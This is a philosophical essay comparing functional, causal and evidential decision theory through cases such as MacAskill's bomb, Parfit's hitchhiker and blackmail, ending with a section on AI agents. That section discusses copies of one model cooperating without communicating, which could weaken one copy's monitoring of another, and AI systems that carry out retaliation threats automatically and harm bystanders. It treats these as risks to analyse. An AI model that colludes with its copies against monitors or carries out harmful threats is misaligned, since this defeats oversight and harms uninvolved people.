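In the cases where the agent has not received the benefit, the agent would have received it only if events had gone differently. That other outcome had an even chance in the two coin cases and was nearly certain in the bomb case. If people find it easier to accept paying Omega than taking the bomb, the odds cannot be the reason. Half of those who would pay Omega end up paying, while hardly anyone who would take the bomb ever encounters it.

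The size of the loss explains only some of the difference. If a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb, an agent who takes Left loses $900 more than she had to, slightly less than the hitchhiker pays. Someone who would pay the driver but still take Right must have another reason for treating the cases differently, and the obvious one is that the driver really did rescue him.

Neither theory gives this fact any weight. Under Guaranteed Payoffs the rescue is irrelevant, because the hitchhiker will stay rescued whether or not he pays. Under FDT, what counts is how probable each benefit was beforehand, and it makes no difference which of them came about. A person who pays in the desert but avoids the bomb must therefore reject both. The simplest view of this kind is that one should accept a loss for the sake of a policy only if the policy has already brought a greater benefit. Its verdicts are:

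| Case | CDT and EDT | FDT | Accept a loss only for a benefit received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| Sleeper | Keep the leg | Cut it off | Cut it off |
| Coin bet, after losing | Keep the dollar | Pay | Keep the dollar |
| Counterfactual mugging | Keep the money | Pay | Keep the money |
| Blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Bomb | Right | Left | Right |

This view is consistent, and a driver would rescue the hitchhiker if he foresaw that the hitchhiker held it. It also costs little compared with following FDT. Someone who holds it gives up an average of $4,950 when Omega tosses its coin and about $100 in the bomb case, but never has to burn to death.

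It is harder to say why a benefit the agent can no longer lose should make a difference. One possible answer is to hold fixed whether the prediction was correct and ask which policy would have served the agent better. The driver correctly predicted that the hitchhiker would pay. If he had been disposed to refuse and the driver had predicted that correctly, he would have died, so his policy of paying served him well. The predictor was wrong about the agent who takes Left. If she had been disposed to take Right on seeing a bomb and the predictor had still been wrong, it would have put no bomb in Left, so her policy of taking Left served her badly.

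But the policy this test recommends depends on what the agent does. If the agent facing the bomb takes Right, the predictor judged her correctly, and with a predictor that judges correctly, the policy of taking Left would have saved her $100. Whichever box she takes, the test recommends the policy she did not have. With the hitchhiker, the test instead recommends whatever he does. If he refuses to pay, the driver misjudged him, and a driver who misjudged a man who would pay would have left him to die.

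The line between a benefit received and one that was only possible is also less clear than it looks. An insurer that cannot enforce its contracts might cover only people it predicts will pay, and collect its premiums at the end of the year. A homeowner whose house did not burn down would have received no money, but most people would say she received something, because she was insured all year. A defender of FDT can say that the loser of the coin bet likewise had a real chance of $2, and even that the agent facing the bomb had an excellent chance of a free box.

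A more natural reason for paying the driver is that she helped the hitchhiker and he owes her something in return. The desert case then differs in principle from the bomb case, because fairness between people doesn't support accepting a loss in return for a benefit that nobody provided.

### Keeping the money and the leg

Critics can avoid the problem by accepting that the cases are parallel and refusing to pay the driver. MacAskill does this, though he adds that it can be good to be the sort of person who pays. Bentham's Bulldog says much the same about blackmail. A person who would refuse is better off, but once the threat has arrived, it is rational to pay the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents." That is true of the agents who the driver correctly judged would not pay, but he misjudged the man who reaches the city and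 refuses, and keeping the money will not put that man back in the desert.

The case of the sleeper is meant to make this refusal easier to accept. Like the hitchhiker, she has already received the benefit of her policy, and FDT tells her to give up her leg even if it is worth almost as much to her as waking was. Under FDT, the hitchhiker should likewise have paid in the city even if the driver had charged him almost $989,900. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the sleeper's sacrifice would plainly be senseless because "the odds that you're awake are already 100%", but the odds that the hitchhiker is in the city are also 100% when he decides whether to pay.

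Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg can point to other differences. The hitchhiker promised to pay and his money goes to the driver, whereas the sleeper promised nothing and her injury helps nobody. These are good reasons to pay the driver, but they can count under CDT too, since a man who cares about honesty and gratitude has more at stake than $1,000. To remove them, suppose an automatic vehicle rescues travellers from the desert only if it predicts that they will burn $1,000 on reaching the city. The traveller has made no promise, and burning the money helps nobody. FDT still recommends burning it, but this is much less appealing than paying a person who stopped to help.

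This weakens the parity argument but does not refute it. Much of the confidence that the hitchhiker should pay seems to come from the promise and the debt. But a defender can reply that $1,000 is a small price for a life even if the money is burned, and that the injury in the leg case distracts readers just as the fire does in the bomb case.

In an earlier example from Schwarz, the benefit is existence. A woman is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT she should therefore have children and be miserable. Nobody predicted her behaviour in this case, and her existence depends on what FDT recommends only because her father used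 the same theory.

A defender can reply that the fair comparison is between families, because a family whose members all followed a theory that advised against having children would have died out. But this explains only why she should be glad that her father followed FDT. She already exists, so she gains no more from her own misery than the sleeper gains from the injury.

### Promises and ways of binding oneself

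A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* asks whether someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs could make credible promises. Another compares such a person to a party that cannot sign contracts or treaties because everyone expects it to break them when convenient. In ordinary life, too, people try to judge whether others will keep their word, and someone whom nobody trusts loses many opportunities.

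Critics answer that a person can follow Guaranteed Payoffs and still bind herself in advance. Nesov describes one way to do this, a contract under which the agent owes a third party $1,000 if she refuses to give Omega $100. Once she has signed it, paying Omega is her cheapest option, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to pay. A contract with a penalty of more than $1,000 would likewise make paying the driver the hitchhiker's cheapest option. Before the driver judges him, such a contract would be worth up to $979,010 to him, and under CDT he should sign it.

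A person can also bind herself without a contract. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives the example of someone who resolves at night to get up early and does so even though she doesn't feel like it in the morning. Schwarz would instead change what the agent wants. He says that if he were designing an agent to do well in a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about what happens to others. A proud man who would rather expose his blackmailer than submit doesn't need FDT to refuse.

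Yudkowsky and Soares reply that binding oneself takes foresight and often costs money, while an agent who follows FDT acts as she would have bound herself to act. This is an advantage when a problem arrives without warning. The person Omega approaches learns of the game only after the toss, when a contract is useless. A critic can accept her loss, since nobody expects a rational person to have prepared for every possible offer.

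Some commitments are also much easier to approve of when they are made than when they must be carried out. One commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that a government that maximised its payoff in every situation would never retaliate against a nuclear attack, and so could not deter one. Many people accept that the threat is useful. But if deterrence fails, retaliation kills millions without saving the country that was attacked, and someone who approved of the threat may reasonably refuse to carry it out. The case is closer to the bomb than to the hitchhiker in that the policy was supposed to prevent the situation in which the agent must now act on it.

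A contract would not help the agent in the bomb case, because no fine could make her prefer burning to death. A penalty for taking Right would only raise the price of staying alive. To bind herself, she would need something that removed her choice, such as a machine that took Left for her, and she would have to install it before the predictor made its prediction. Under CDT, she should install it if it cost less than about $100. If the predictor then wrongly predicted Right, the machine would take Left and she would burn to death without having chosen to.

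## Whether a good policy makes each act under it rational

Defenders and critics of FDT agree about a machine that would take Left for the agent, but they disagree about what she should do when she has to choose a box herself. Both think that, before the forecast, she should want to be someone who would take Left on seeing a bomb. Defenders infer that she should take Left when she sees one. Critics reject the inference, because a disposition can be good to have even when acting on it is foolish.

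### Judging acts and judging agents

MacAskill borrows two distinctions from moral philosophy in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The first is between a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which people use to decide what to do. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than if she thinks only about checkmate. Similarly, an act utilitarian believes that the right act is the one that maximises total wellbeing, but she may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie.

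The second distinction concerns what a theory evaluates. Decision theorists usually evaluate acts, but one can also evaluate characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules. MacAskill calls all of these *evaluative focal points*. The philosopher Brad Hooker, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so on his view the right act need not have the best consequences.

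MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do something similar. They mostly ask which theory would bring the most utility to an agent who followed it throughout her life, and then judge her acts by whether they conform to that theory. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival. He adds that no standard decision theory would be the best procedure for a person to follow, because nobody could do the calculations at every moment, and he is glad to rely on rough rules instead.

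Demski answers that FDT can evaluate an algorithm's output for a particular input, which is much narrower than a lifelong procedure. A person's limited ability to calculate hardly affects which output would be best in one situation. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay turns FDT into a criterion of rightness. Suppose someone is building an agent that will face a known problem. Under CDT, the builder should consider how the design will affect both the agent's act and any forecast of it. On this criterion, the right act is the one the best-designed agent would perform.

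This answers MacAskill's complaint that FDT and CDT are not rival theories, since both now state what makes an act right. But it does not explain why an agent looking at a bomb should judge her act by what would have suited her builder.

### Global CDT

MacAskill proposes *global CDT*, which applies the same standard to acts, dispositions, rules and character. The right one of each is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect, although the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. The cooperator may do better overall if she will face many such dilemmas, or if other people can tell what she is like. MacAskill says much the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

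In the bomb case, global CDT seems to imply that the agent should have been disposed to take Left but should now take Right. The two judgements are consistent because one is about a disposition and the other is about an act.

Whether global CDT favours the disposition depends on when one assesses it, however. Global CDT judges a disposition by its effects, and in MacAskill's case the only good effect the agent's willingness to take Left could have was on the forecast. Once the simulation is over, the disposition can only lead to her death, so she should want to be rid of it. If the long-dead predictor ran the simulation before she was born, she never had a causal reason to acquire the disposition.

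Demski argues that if global CDT evaluates everything, it must also evaluate the output of the agent's algorithm. If changing that output also changes what the predictor's simulation does, then the best output when the agent sees a bomb is Left, even on causal grounds. Under global CDT, outputting Left is then right and taking Left is wrong, but the agent cannot do one without the other. MacAskill would presumably tell her to go by the evaluation of the act, while a defender of FDT would say that her deliberation settles the output. The two sides would therefore still disagree within global CDT, about which evaluation should guide her decision.

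### Rational irrationality

The idea that a good disposition can lead to bad acts is much older than FDT. Parfit (2001) defends it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with an example named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and may kill the whole family even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. While insane, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

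Parfit adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so these acts are not needed to convince the robber that the man is insane. They have only bad effects, although they come from a disposition that may have saved the family. According to Parfit, it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but what he does in that state is still irrational.

The example refutes the claim that a useful disposition justifies everything a person does because of it. It is less of a problem for FDT, because the robber is responding to the drug and would leave even if the man would not burn his manuscripts. FDT therefore gives the man no reason to burn them. In the bomb case, the predictor responds to the act in dispute, so a defender of FDT can consistently say that the man should spare his manuscripts and the agent should take Left.

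MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single act is both rational and irrational. He prefers to say that the act is irrational and the disposition behind it is rational. Parfit also calls the act irrational, so this difference is only one of wording.

### Gauthier and the farmer's assurance

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that the value of a whole course of action can give an agent a reason to perform each part of it. He adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting the two fields together. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so returning the help would take effort and bring him nothing. The farmer is also a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge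 of sincerity, so a false promise to help is unlikely to work.

If the farmer believes that he should always do what is best for him from each moment on, he knows that he will not return the help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will, and both men harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He cannot choose both to give a sincere assurance and to break it, because giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and that is his reason for helping when the time comes. Gauthier argues that it would not help the farmer to weigh his reasons one way when giving the assurance and another way later, because if he foresaw this change he could not give the assurance sincerely.

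Gauthier's earlier claim was bolder. As Parfit reports it, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition the agent acquired because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better. In Parfit's counterexample, which also involves a bomb, two men on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One aims to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off the bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the second man to keep the coconut and die.

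Gauthier at first accepted this, but later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. The man who is about to die because he won't give up a coconut no longer has such a reason. Parfit then supposes that the disposition had once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On the revised view, it is still rational for him to keep the coconut because the disposition has done him more good than harm, even though he would soon be free if he gave it up.

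Parfit thinks Gauthier would do better to require that the disposition benefit the agent while she acts on it. But the farmer's trustworthiness benefits him when he gives his assurance, not when he works in his neighbour's field. With this requirement, Gauthier could no longer show that the farmer should help.

The coconut case closely resembles MacAskill's. In both, a disposition meant to keep a danger away has failed through someone else's mistake, and acting on it will be fatal. If the agent had made herself willing to take Left because of the predictor, Gauthier's early view would support taking the bomb. His revised view would support it only if the disposition had already benefited her more than burning would harm her. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a recent defence of FDT, describes his position as allowing an agent to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave her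 worse off than never having made it. On this reading, he would take one box when both are transparent but pay the $100 in the bomb case.

That combination gives up the benefit of the policy of taking Left. The farmer has to keep his assurance only after it has worked and his neighbour has helped him, whereas the agent has to keep her resolution to take the bomb only after it has failed. Someone who abandons failed resolutions would always abandon this one, so the predictor would almost always forecast Right and she would have to pay. She also could not make the resolution sincerely, for the reason Gauthier gives about the farmer.

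### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen rejects separability and calls his alternative *resolute choice*. On this view, an agent who has adopted the best available plan can rationally carry it out, even if she would choose differently if she considered the remaining options by themselves. The main argument for resolute choice is that an agent without such resolve has to treat her later self as another person. She must predict that person's choices and sometimes accept a loss to prevent them.

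*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* describes an imagined argument between a person's earlier and later selves about the transparent-box problem. The earlier self wants to leave the $1,000 behind so that the predictor will provide the million. The later self replies that the million is already there or not, and that she is the one choosing. According to the essay, the later self should not win automatically, because they are the same person and favouring the earlier self generally leaves that person better off.

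The later self has a stronger case than the essay allows. She usually knows more, and people sensibly revise plans when they learn something relevant. In the bomb case, she has learned that the plan will kill her. Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice involves a clash of perspectives, because it seems compelling from one perspective but can guide action only from another. The agent can see the merit of a plan to take Left by thinking about the time before the forecast, but she has to carry it out in front of the bomb.

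The essay also uses resoluteness to argue against the critics, adapting Spencer's example of the two rooms. In the first room, the agent now burns to death instead of getting $35. The second room has a cookie in place of the $40 envelope, and its two boxes now hold many years of bliss and a year of torment followed by death. If enough bliss is at stake, an agent who follows CDT foresees that she would take a box and almost certainly get the torment. She therefore enters the first room and burns, although she could have entered the second and taken the cookie.

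A causal decision theorist might answer that she should resolve to take the cookie and then keep her resolution. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* replies that the same resolve would justify leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box, which Guaranteed Payoffs forbids. The parallel is imperfect because the agent choosing the cookie does not know where the bliss is, so she is not taking an option she knows is worse. A critic could therefore allow resolve only when the agent is uncertain, but would need a reason for drawing the line there and could no longer say that agents should always choose afresh.

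On McClennen's theory of resolute choice, the agent should take Left, despite the bomb, if she learned about the predictor in advance and planned to take Left whatever she saw. MacAskill does not mention any such plan. If she first learns of the predictor from the note, she has no plan to keep, so the theory gives her no reason to take Left.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) proposes a theory that does not depend on earlier plans. He begins with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals and finishes within two minutes. Eve values the whole apple at 1 and each piece in proportion to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, an outcome she values at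 −10.

Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. Under both CDT and EDT she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne hold that this is not a fault in the theories and shows only that Eve would benefit from being able to bind herself. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying she would do fine in a different situation.

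His *cohesive decision theory* tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It compares strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. The value of a strategy *s* is

CoEU(*s*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *s*) × *iu*(*w*),

where the sum covers every possible world *w*. The term *ic*(*w* : *s*) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows *s*, and *iu*(*w*) is the utility she initially gives to *w*. She should act as the best strategy prescribes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, summarise this as doing what one would have wanted to bind oneself to do at the beginning of one's life, before anyone made any predictions.

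Meacham stresses that such an agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The theory therefore applies even if she has only just heard of the predictor. Its verdict depends on how she evaluates a strategy. If she treats the strategy as evidence, she should take Left, because her initial credence in meeting this bomb is tiny if she would take Left. If she considers only the strategy's effects, she should still take Left, provided the predictor ran its simulation during her life. If it ran the simulation before she was born, she should take Right, because nothing in her life could have affected the forecast. Isaacs and Levinstein's summary removes this exception by having her bind herself before all predictions.

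The obvious objection is that she should act on her current beliefs, not her initial ones. Meacham thinks this is hard to state without assuming the standard theory. He also says that people are justified in accepting a version of his theory to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. By that standard, which is reasonable, anyone who finds it absurd to take the bomb has a reason to reject a theory that recommends it. He admits that his theories have other odd results. They imply that an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects that she will drink.

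The different accounts of what makes an act rational have these results in the bomb case:

| An act is rational if | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Its own effects are best | Right |
| It comes from a disposition that the agent acquired because she reasonably expected to benefit | Left, if she acquired it for that reason |
| It comes from a disposition that she still has reason to think has benefited her | Right, unless it had already brought her a greater benefit |
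| It carries out the best plan, which she adopted earlier | Left, if she made such a plan |
| It belongs to the strategy that she would have bound herself to follow | Left, except on the causal version if the forecast came before her birth |

Only the last of these gives FDT's defenders roughly what they need, a reason to take Left that does not depend on the agent's past actions.

### Theories that recommend their own replacement

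Demski points out that followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT in advance, while followers of FDT would keep it. This is part of his argument for inferring which acts are rational from which policies are best. He thinks that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should consist of the best acts. MacAskill separates these levels, which makes the argument clearer but does not refute it.

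Meacham explains that a decision theory can fail to recommend itself without being at fault. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet, and she knows she will forget. She would now rather follow the rule "always bet on heads" than EDT, because she expects to be less informed when she bets. The same happens if she expects her values to change. Meacham sets such cases aside and finds that the standard theories still fail to recommend themselves. Under EDT, an agent would rather be a one-boxer when the boxes are transparent, and under CDT, Eve would rather follow a rule that stops after 100 pieces. He counts this as a reason to look for another theory, though not a conclusive one.

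In the bomb case, whether an agent would switch to FDT depends on when she has the chance:

| When she can switch | Under CDT | Under EDT | Under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Switch to FDT | Switch to FDT | Keep FDT |
| After the forecast, before she looks | Keep CDT | Switch to FDT | Keep FDT |
| After she sees the bomb | Keep CDT | Keep EDT | Keep FDT |

CDT recommends switching to FDT only while the switch can still influence the prediction. More generally, an agent who follows CDT would choose a successor that takes account of predictions made after the switch and ignores earlier ones, which is not quite FDT. The two sides disagree about what the agent should do after she has seen the bomb, and at that point each of the three theories recommends itself. FDT does so only because it still uses the probabilities from before she looked.

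Parfit describes an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan that applies to any argument of this kind. Gauthier had argued that his theory is true because people should believe it according to the standard theory of self-interest. Kagan replied that the two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for Gauthier's. Likewise, the fact that CDT would recommend adopting FDT cannot show that FDT is the true account of rational action.

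A defender of FDT can answer that the argument is meant to discredit CDT and does not rely on CDT being correct. But a criterion of rightness can be true even if it recommends that people not follow it, as act utilitarianism may. The argument is more damaging to CDT as a guide to deliberation, because anyone who offers it as a guide must admit that an agent would often do well to replace it.

Self-endorsement alone proves very little. A theory that required people to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and ranked theories by how often their followers did so, would endorse itself perfectly. FDT's standard, expected utility, is far more sensible, but critics object to calculating it from the prior. Demski himself says that FDT "may not be the only" stable standard of this kind, though he adds that CDT and EDT clearly are not stable.

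### Giving up the word "rational"

In 2026, the online debate turned to whether defenders of FDT need to call taking Left rational. One proposal treats FDT as a theory of commitment, which would let them concede the word "rational" to the critics. Under this proposal, a person could make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. If she later faced the bomb, she would take Left out of loyalty to that commitment.

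This makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people do keep resolutions they have come to regret. But anyone who accepts the proposal concedes MacAskill's main point, which was about how an agent should choose. The proposal also depends on whether people can commit themselves to acts they think would be irrational. Gauthier argued that they often cannot. He thought that leaders who believed nuclear retaliation to be irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. Parfit replied that such intentions may be hard to form but are not always impossible, and that someone could use drugs or hypnosis to form them. If Gauthier is right about most people, the proposal undermines itself, because they could make the commitment only by giving up the belief that keeping it would be irrational.

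Even if she succeeded, the strength of her commitment would not justify the act. Parfit considers a man on the island who cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut. Parfit says the man's inability may excuse him from some criticism but does not make his refusal rational. The same is true of an agent who tries to take Right and finds that she cannot.

The commitment-based theory and FDT differ about a person who has never made the commitment. Others are therefore too quick to object that the word "commitment" is unnecessary because, if the theory always gives the same instructions as FDT, one might as well call those instructions right.

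### An agent who never had a chance to commit

Suppose that someone comes into existence, with a full set of beliefs and desires, a moment before she receives a blackmailer's threat. The blackmailer threatens only people it expects to pay and is rarely wrong, but it has wrongly predicted that she will pay. She has made no plan and has had no time to commit herself to refusing. Under FDT, she should still refuse and accept the ruin that follows. Telling her that it is beneficial to be the kind of person who refuses does not help her, because she is about to lose a great deal by refusing.

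One side of the 2026 debate concluded that FDT needs a metaphysical claim to justify refusing blackmail. The agent might believe that situations in which nobody threatens her are as real as her own, so that her refusal benefits someone. She might think she could be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, or that her choice can make the past different. Any of these beliefs would give her a reason to refuse, but most people hold none of them, and FDT's defenders seldom claim to.

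One answer from FDT's defenders is that every decision theory has agents consider things that never happen. An agent who follows CDT compares acts she will not perform, and nobody concludes that these acts exist in another world. This is correct, but the theories still differ. An agent who follows CDT considers different ways her present situation might continue, while one who follows FDT also gives weight to situations she knows she is not in.

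Another answer is that refusing is like a move in poker. A good strategy may require a player to fold some hands at random, even if she will never play again, and game theorists recommend this without any claims about other worlds. The comparison does not help much, because the agent who refuses the blackmailer loses nearly everything, while folding is no worse in expectation than the player's other good moves. When both players use their best strategies, every move that a player sometimes makes has the same expected value for her at that point.

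The best answer to the metaphysical argument is that a person can value acting on the best policy. She can regard an act as good because it belongs to the strategy that does best by her prior, without believing that unrealised possibilities exist. The argument therefore goes too far if it is meant to show that FDT is incoherent without other worlds, but it does show that FDT needs a further premise. The agreed facts about what the policy would have achieved do not imply that the newly created agent has a reason to act on it, so someone can reject that premise without making an arithmetic mistake.

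### What remains without the word

Part of the dispute is verbal. Both sides can agree that Left is better ex ante and Right is better ex post. If they disagree only about which of these standards the word "rational" refers to, they could stop arguing. People who care only about which dispositions to encourage or acquire could also stop, since they don't need to evaluate the act separately.

Agreeing on this much, however, does not tell the agent which box to take. Suppose she has become so firmly disposed to take Left that she can take Right only if she first swallows a pill lying beside the boxes. Parfit thinks someone in this position should try to lose the disposition, and under CDT or EDT she should swallow the pill, pay the $100 and live. Under FDT she should not swallow it, because planning to swallow the pill on seeing a bomb amounts to planning to take Right, and a predictor who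 foresaw that plan would almost always have put a bomb in Left. The two sides would give her opposite advice about the pill even if neither used the word "rational".

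## AI agents that keep to a policy when disaster is certain

The pill lets a person escape a disposition she already has. A developer building an AI agent could leave out any such escape, and would therefore have to decide in advance what the agent should do if it sees a bomb in Left.

FDT was developed with such agents in mind at MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Some features of MacAskill's case that are far-fetched for a person are ordinary for software. Anyone who has a program can copy it and run the copy to see what the original would do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that two AI agents may even use the same module to make their decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one language model, warns that models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies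 without communicating, which could make it riskier to have one copy monitor another. Wei Dai's worry about selfish choosers matters less for AI systems, since he sees no good reason to give them selfish values.

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory partly by whether one would like an agent who follows it to exist. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* quotes them arguing that anyone would be delighted to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

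### What a designer should want

Bentham's Bulldog replies that decision theory is about which choices are sensible, not how to program an AI, so someone interested only in programming should not present their answer as a rival to CDT. This is a fair objection to the claim that taking the bomb is rational, but it doesn't help a developer, who still has to choose a disposition for the agent and may not care whether philosophers would call it rational.

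MacAskill discusses the design question and thinks the answer depends on the world the agent is in. Suppose his daughter faces opaque boxes filled by a long-dead predictor. If MacAskill didn't know what was in them, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT, but if he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. If the world burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory.

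The same holds in the bomb case. A designer who could see the bomb would want the agent to take Right. But a developer normally sets an agent's dispositions before anyone predicts its choices. At that stage, even CDT recommends building an agent that would take Left, if the predictor is as reliable as the one in MacAskill's example.

MacAskill concludes that the best procedure to put into an AI would be "far messier" than CDT, EDT or FDT, and would depend on particular facts and on the agent's computing resources. He is probably right, although FDT's recommendation already varies with some of these facts, including the stakes and the predictor's error rate. But somebody has to estimate both, and the agent will keep using the estimates after it has seen evidence that they were wrong.

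### Giving the agent different preferences

Schwarz accepts that one can ask which decision rule an engineer should give an agent that will face many situations. He allows that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better with FDT. But an engineer can also change what the agent cares about, and Schwarz thinks evolution may have done this with people.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the clone does. But if she cares about the clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants the lowest total. Her silence cuts the total from ten years to two if the clone stays silent, and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses. Silence is therefore never worse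 than confessing, so she can follow CDT and still cooperate.

The pride that makes Schwarz's blackmail victim refuse to pay works differently from FDT. Suppose an agent following CDT values not giving in at $10,000, and a blackmailer demands $100. The agent refuses if the threatened harm is less than $10,100. An agent following FDT has a limit that depends on the blackmailer:

| The blackmailer | Proud agent following CDT refuses if the harm is below | Agent following FDT refuses if the harm is below |
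|---|---|---|
| Threatens everyone | $10,100 | $100 |
| Threatens those it expects to pay, and errs once in 100 times | $10,100 | $9,900 |
| Threatens those it expects to pay, and errs once in a million times | $10,100 | About $100 million |

The proud agent doesn't need to know how well the blackmailer predicts. It also refuses only when the threatened loss is below a limit, which reduces the damage if its designer misjudged the world. However, it refuses even blackmailers who would have threatened it anyway, and a blackmailer who knows the limit can threaten a loss above it.

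An agent that values its survival at $10 million would take Left out of pride only if it disliked taking Right by nearly that amount. Ordinary pride is not that strong, and in MacAskill's case there is nobody to defy. If an agent did have this odd preference, Left would no longer be the worse option by its own values, and Guaranteed Payoffs would permit taking it.

Schwarz concedes that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. That is less reassuring for software, because developers already run AI models in simulated situations before deciding whether and how to release them, which is close to what MacAskill's predictor does.

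### Carrying out a threat by mistake

An agent that takes Left relies entirely on estimates it made before it looked. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of such an agent, each worth $10 million, and all of them believe that the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. If the predictor actually errs once in 1,000 times, the bombs destroy about 1,000 copies, at a cost of $10 billion. Taking Right would have cost about $100 million in total. The copies all make the same mistake, whereas a million people would probably disagree about how far to trust the predictor.

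Threats can spread the damage to others. Imagine an AI system that defends a company's network and threatens to disable the systems of anyone who attacks it. An attack would cost the company $100 million. Retaliating would do a further $500 million of damage, some of it to the company and some to bystanders, and would recover nothing. Without the threat, the chance of an attack this year is 10%. Let *p* be the chance of an attack despite the threat, and *q* the chance of a false alarm that sets off the retaliation. In millions of dollars,

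expected gain from the threat = 100 × (0.1 − *p*) − 500 × (*p* + *q*).

| Attacks despite the threat | False alarms | Saved by deterrence | Expected cost of retaliation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | $9 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| 1% | 1% | $9 million | $10 million | −$1 million |
| 2% | None | $8 million | $10 million | −$2 million |
| 10% | None | $0 | $50 million | −$50 million |

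In the second row, the threat still prevents nine attacks out of ten, yet it does more harm than good. In the last row, the attackers ignore threats.

FDT recommends only some of the threats that would deter someone. With accurate estimates, an agent following FDT would make the threat only in the first row. The danger is that an agent wrongly believes it is in the first row. If an attack comes, an agent following CDT sees that retaliation would achieve nothing, so it holds back and its loss stays at $100 million. An agent following FDT retaliates because its earlier estimates still favour the policy, even if the attack is good evidence that those estimates were wrong.

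A careful designer can write exceptions into the policy. If a second sensor catches nine out of ten false alarms and never dismisses a real attack, the expected result in the second row changes from a loss of $1 million to a gain of $3.5 million. But if attackers can imitate a false alarm, the exception weakens the deterrent, so the agent has some reason to do without it. Refusing to pay is usually safer than retaliating, since a company that defies a ransomware extortionist mainly loses its own data.

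Philosophers discussed this problem earlier in the context of nuclear strategy. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considered a nation that can probably prevent an unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill many innocent people and do no good. He argued that it could be right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out. Like Gauthier, he saw an obstacle to forming it, because a fully rational and morally good leader could not do so and might have to corrupt herself first.

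Kavka's leader has trouble making her threat sincere, but she can still change her mind if deterrence fails. The developer of an AI system can easily program it to carry out a threat automatically, which may make the threat more credible than a human promise, but then nobody may be able to stop the system if deterrence fails.

### Commitment races

Agents that keep their commitments also have a reason to make them early. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash.

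*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalises this to agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. The agent that commits first can therefore control the others. By "first", Kokotajlo means before learning of the others' commitments, regardless of clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent may want to do it as soon as possible, when it knows least about whom it will meet.

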